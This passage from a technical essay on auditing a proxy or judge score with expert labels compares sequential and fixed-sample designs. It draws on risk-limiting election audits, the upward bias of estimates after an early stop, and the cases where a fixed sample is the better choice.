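Most of the saving over the earlier confidence sequence came from the predictions and the betting scheme. Choosing the stratum saved a further 26% on the Kenyan data but only 4% on CleanCoNLL. The fixed sample in the last column uses neither strata nor predictions, so the first two rows don't show that sequential audits need fewer labels than well-designed fixed ones. In the last two rows, even this plain fixed sample needed at most about half as many labels as ATLAS, although its figures assume the team knows the true variance.

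Choosing the stratum helped more when only some errors affected the score. Estimating Kenyan diversity to within 5% took 1,625 labels, compared with 2,550 with random sampling. For the F1 score on human-made objects in ReImageNet, it took 2,250 labels instead of 7,638.

When Lin and colleagues made the Kenyan predictions strongly overconfident, ATLAS needed 43% more labels than random selection. Quotas based on a judge's confidence are vulnerable to confident mistakes in the same way.

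A Bayesian model needed only 250 labels for the diversity score. Its interval contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs, but it contained the true value at every check in only 71. A team that trusts the model could save many labels, but the method doesn't guarantee coverage when the team stops early.

### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials use sequential audits to check machine counts against paper ballots. A *risk-limiting audit* draws random ballots until they provide strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never do, the audit continues to a full hand count. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported winner did not win.

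*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an election audit based on Wald's sequential test, with a risk limit of 10%. If the reported winner has 60% of the vote, the auditors start with 1 and multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot that favours the winner and by 0.82 for each other valid vote. They stop if the result exceeds 9.9 and count everything by hand if it falls below 0.011. If the reported share is right, this takes 120 ballots on average, compared with 480 for a 55% share and 3,860 for a 52% share.

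Auditors need far fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's reading of it, much as score-based correction uses the proxy scores. If the margin is 5% of the ballots cast, 96 ballots without a discrepancy are enough. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a U.S. Senate race. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that the race was decided by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. At that margin, Lindeman and Stark's comparison rule would need about 40 ballots.

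A risk-limiting audit treats the reported result as unconfirmed until the evidence supports it, and an equivalence test treats a proxy the same way. A team auditing a proxy could keep labelling until a confidence sequence lies entirely within the team's equivalence margin, and not rely on the proxy until then.

The full hand count is harder to apply to gold-label audits. The team can't afford to label 100,000 answers, so it needs another fallback for when the labels run out, such as sending all high-scoring answers for human review. Lindeman and Stark also assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation under rules fixed beforehand, but answers that experts rate for helpfulness often have no correct rating in that sense.

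Auditors make mistakes even with ballots. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that one county found ten discrepancies in a hand count that wasn't a risk-limiting audit, and traced all ten to the people counting. Officials could resolve these by rechecking the ballots. With a 5% margin, a single ballot that the machine gave to the winner and the auditors gave to a loser adds 140 ballots to the comparison audit, so such readings are worth checking carefully. In an audit of a proxy, random auditor errors also delay stopping, while a shared bias can make the audit stop early and report a wrong answer with high confidence.

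The order in which items are checked also matters. Lindeman and Stark warn that if auditors sort a batch of ballots by precinct to save time, they must finish the batch before deciding whether to stop. Otherwise, the precincts checked first will be overrepresented. Similarly, if experts set difficult answers aside and the team stops before they label them, the sample will contain too many easy answers.

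### The estimate after an early stop

An audit that stops early because of a striking result tends to overestimate the size of the effect. Suppose the true shift in the top decile is −0.05, and the team tests the results after 50 labels and again after 100, using Pocock's thresholds. The team stops at the first test about 16% of the time, and the average estimate in those cases is −0.115, more than double the true shift. The average estimate over all audits is about −0.055.

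*Effect of Interim Adaptations in Group Sequential Designs* (2019) reports the same effect in a simulated two-stage trial of a treatment that did nothing. The estimated benefit averaged 0.25 standard deviations in the runs that stopped at the first stage.

A team that stops early should report an interval that accounts for repeated looks at the data, and avoid using the point estimate to correct its scores. For an accurate correction, it can collect a new fixed-size sample after stopping.

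### When a fixed sample is better

A fixed sample is better when the team mainly wants an estimate, for example to correct an average score or to serve as a baseline for later audits, because stopping early makes the estimate less precise. An audit that stops once the top decile has clearly failed may also have too few labels from the other nine deciles to answer questions about them.

Early stopping also saves little if the labels all arrive together, or if the team has already paid for the experts' time. Pocock found that slow reporting of results was a common obstacle in cancer trials. Interim results can also influence the people doing the work, so Pocock advised keeping the results secret. Auditors who learn that the proxy is failing may start to look for faults, which would undo some of the benefit of blinding.

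Sequential methods are most useful when labels arrive slowly and are expensive, and the divergence could be much larger than the smallest one that matters. Even then, one or two planned looks are usually enough. A confidence sequence is worth its extra width when the team can't commit to a schedule, for instance when it monitors a deployed system continuously and may need to act at any time.
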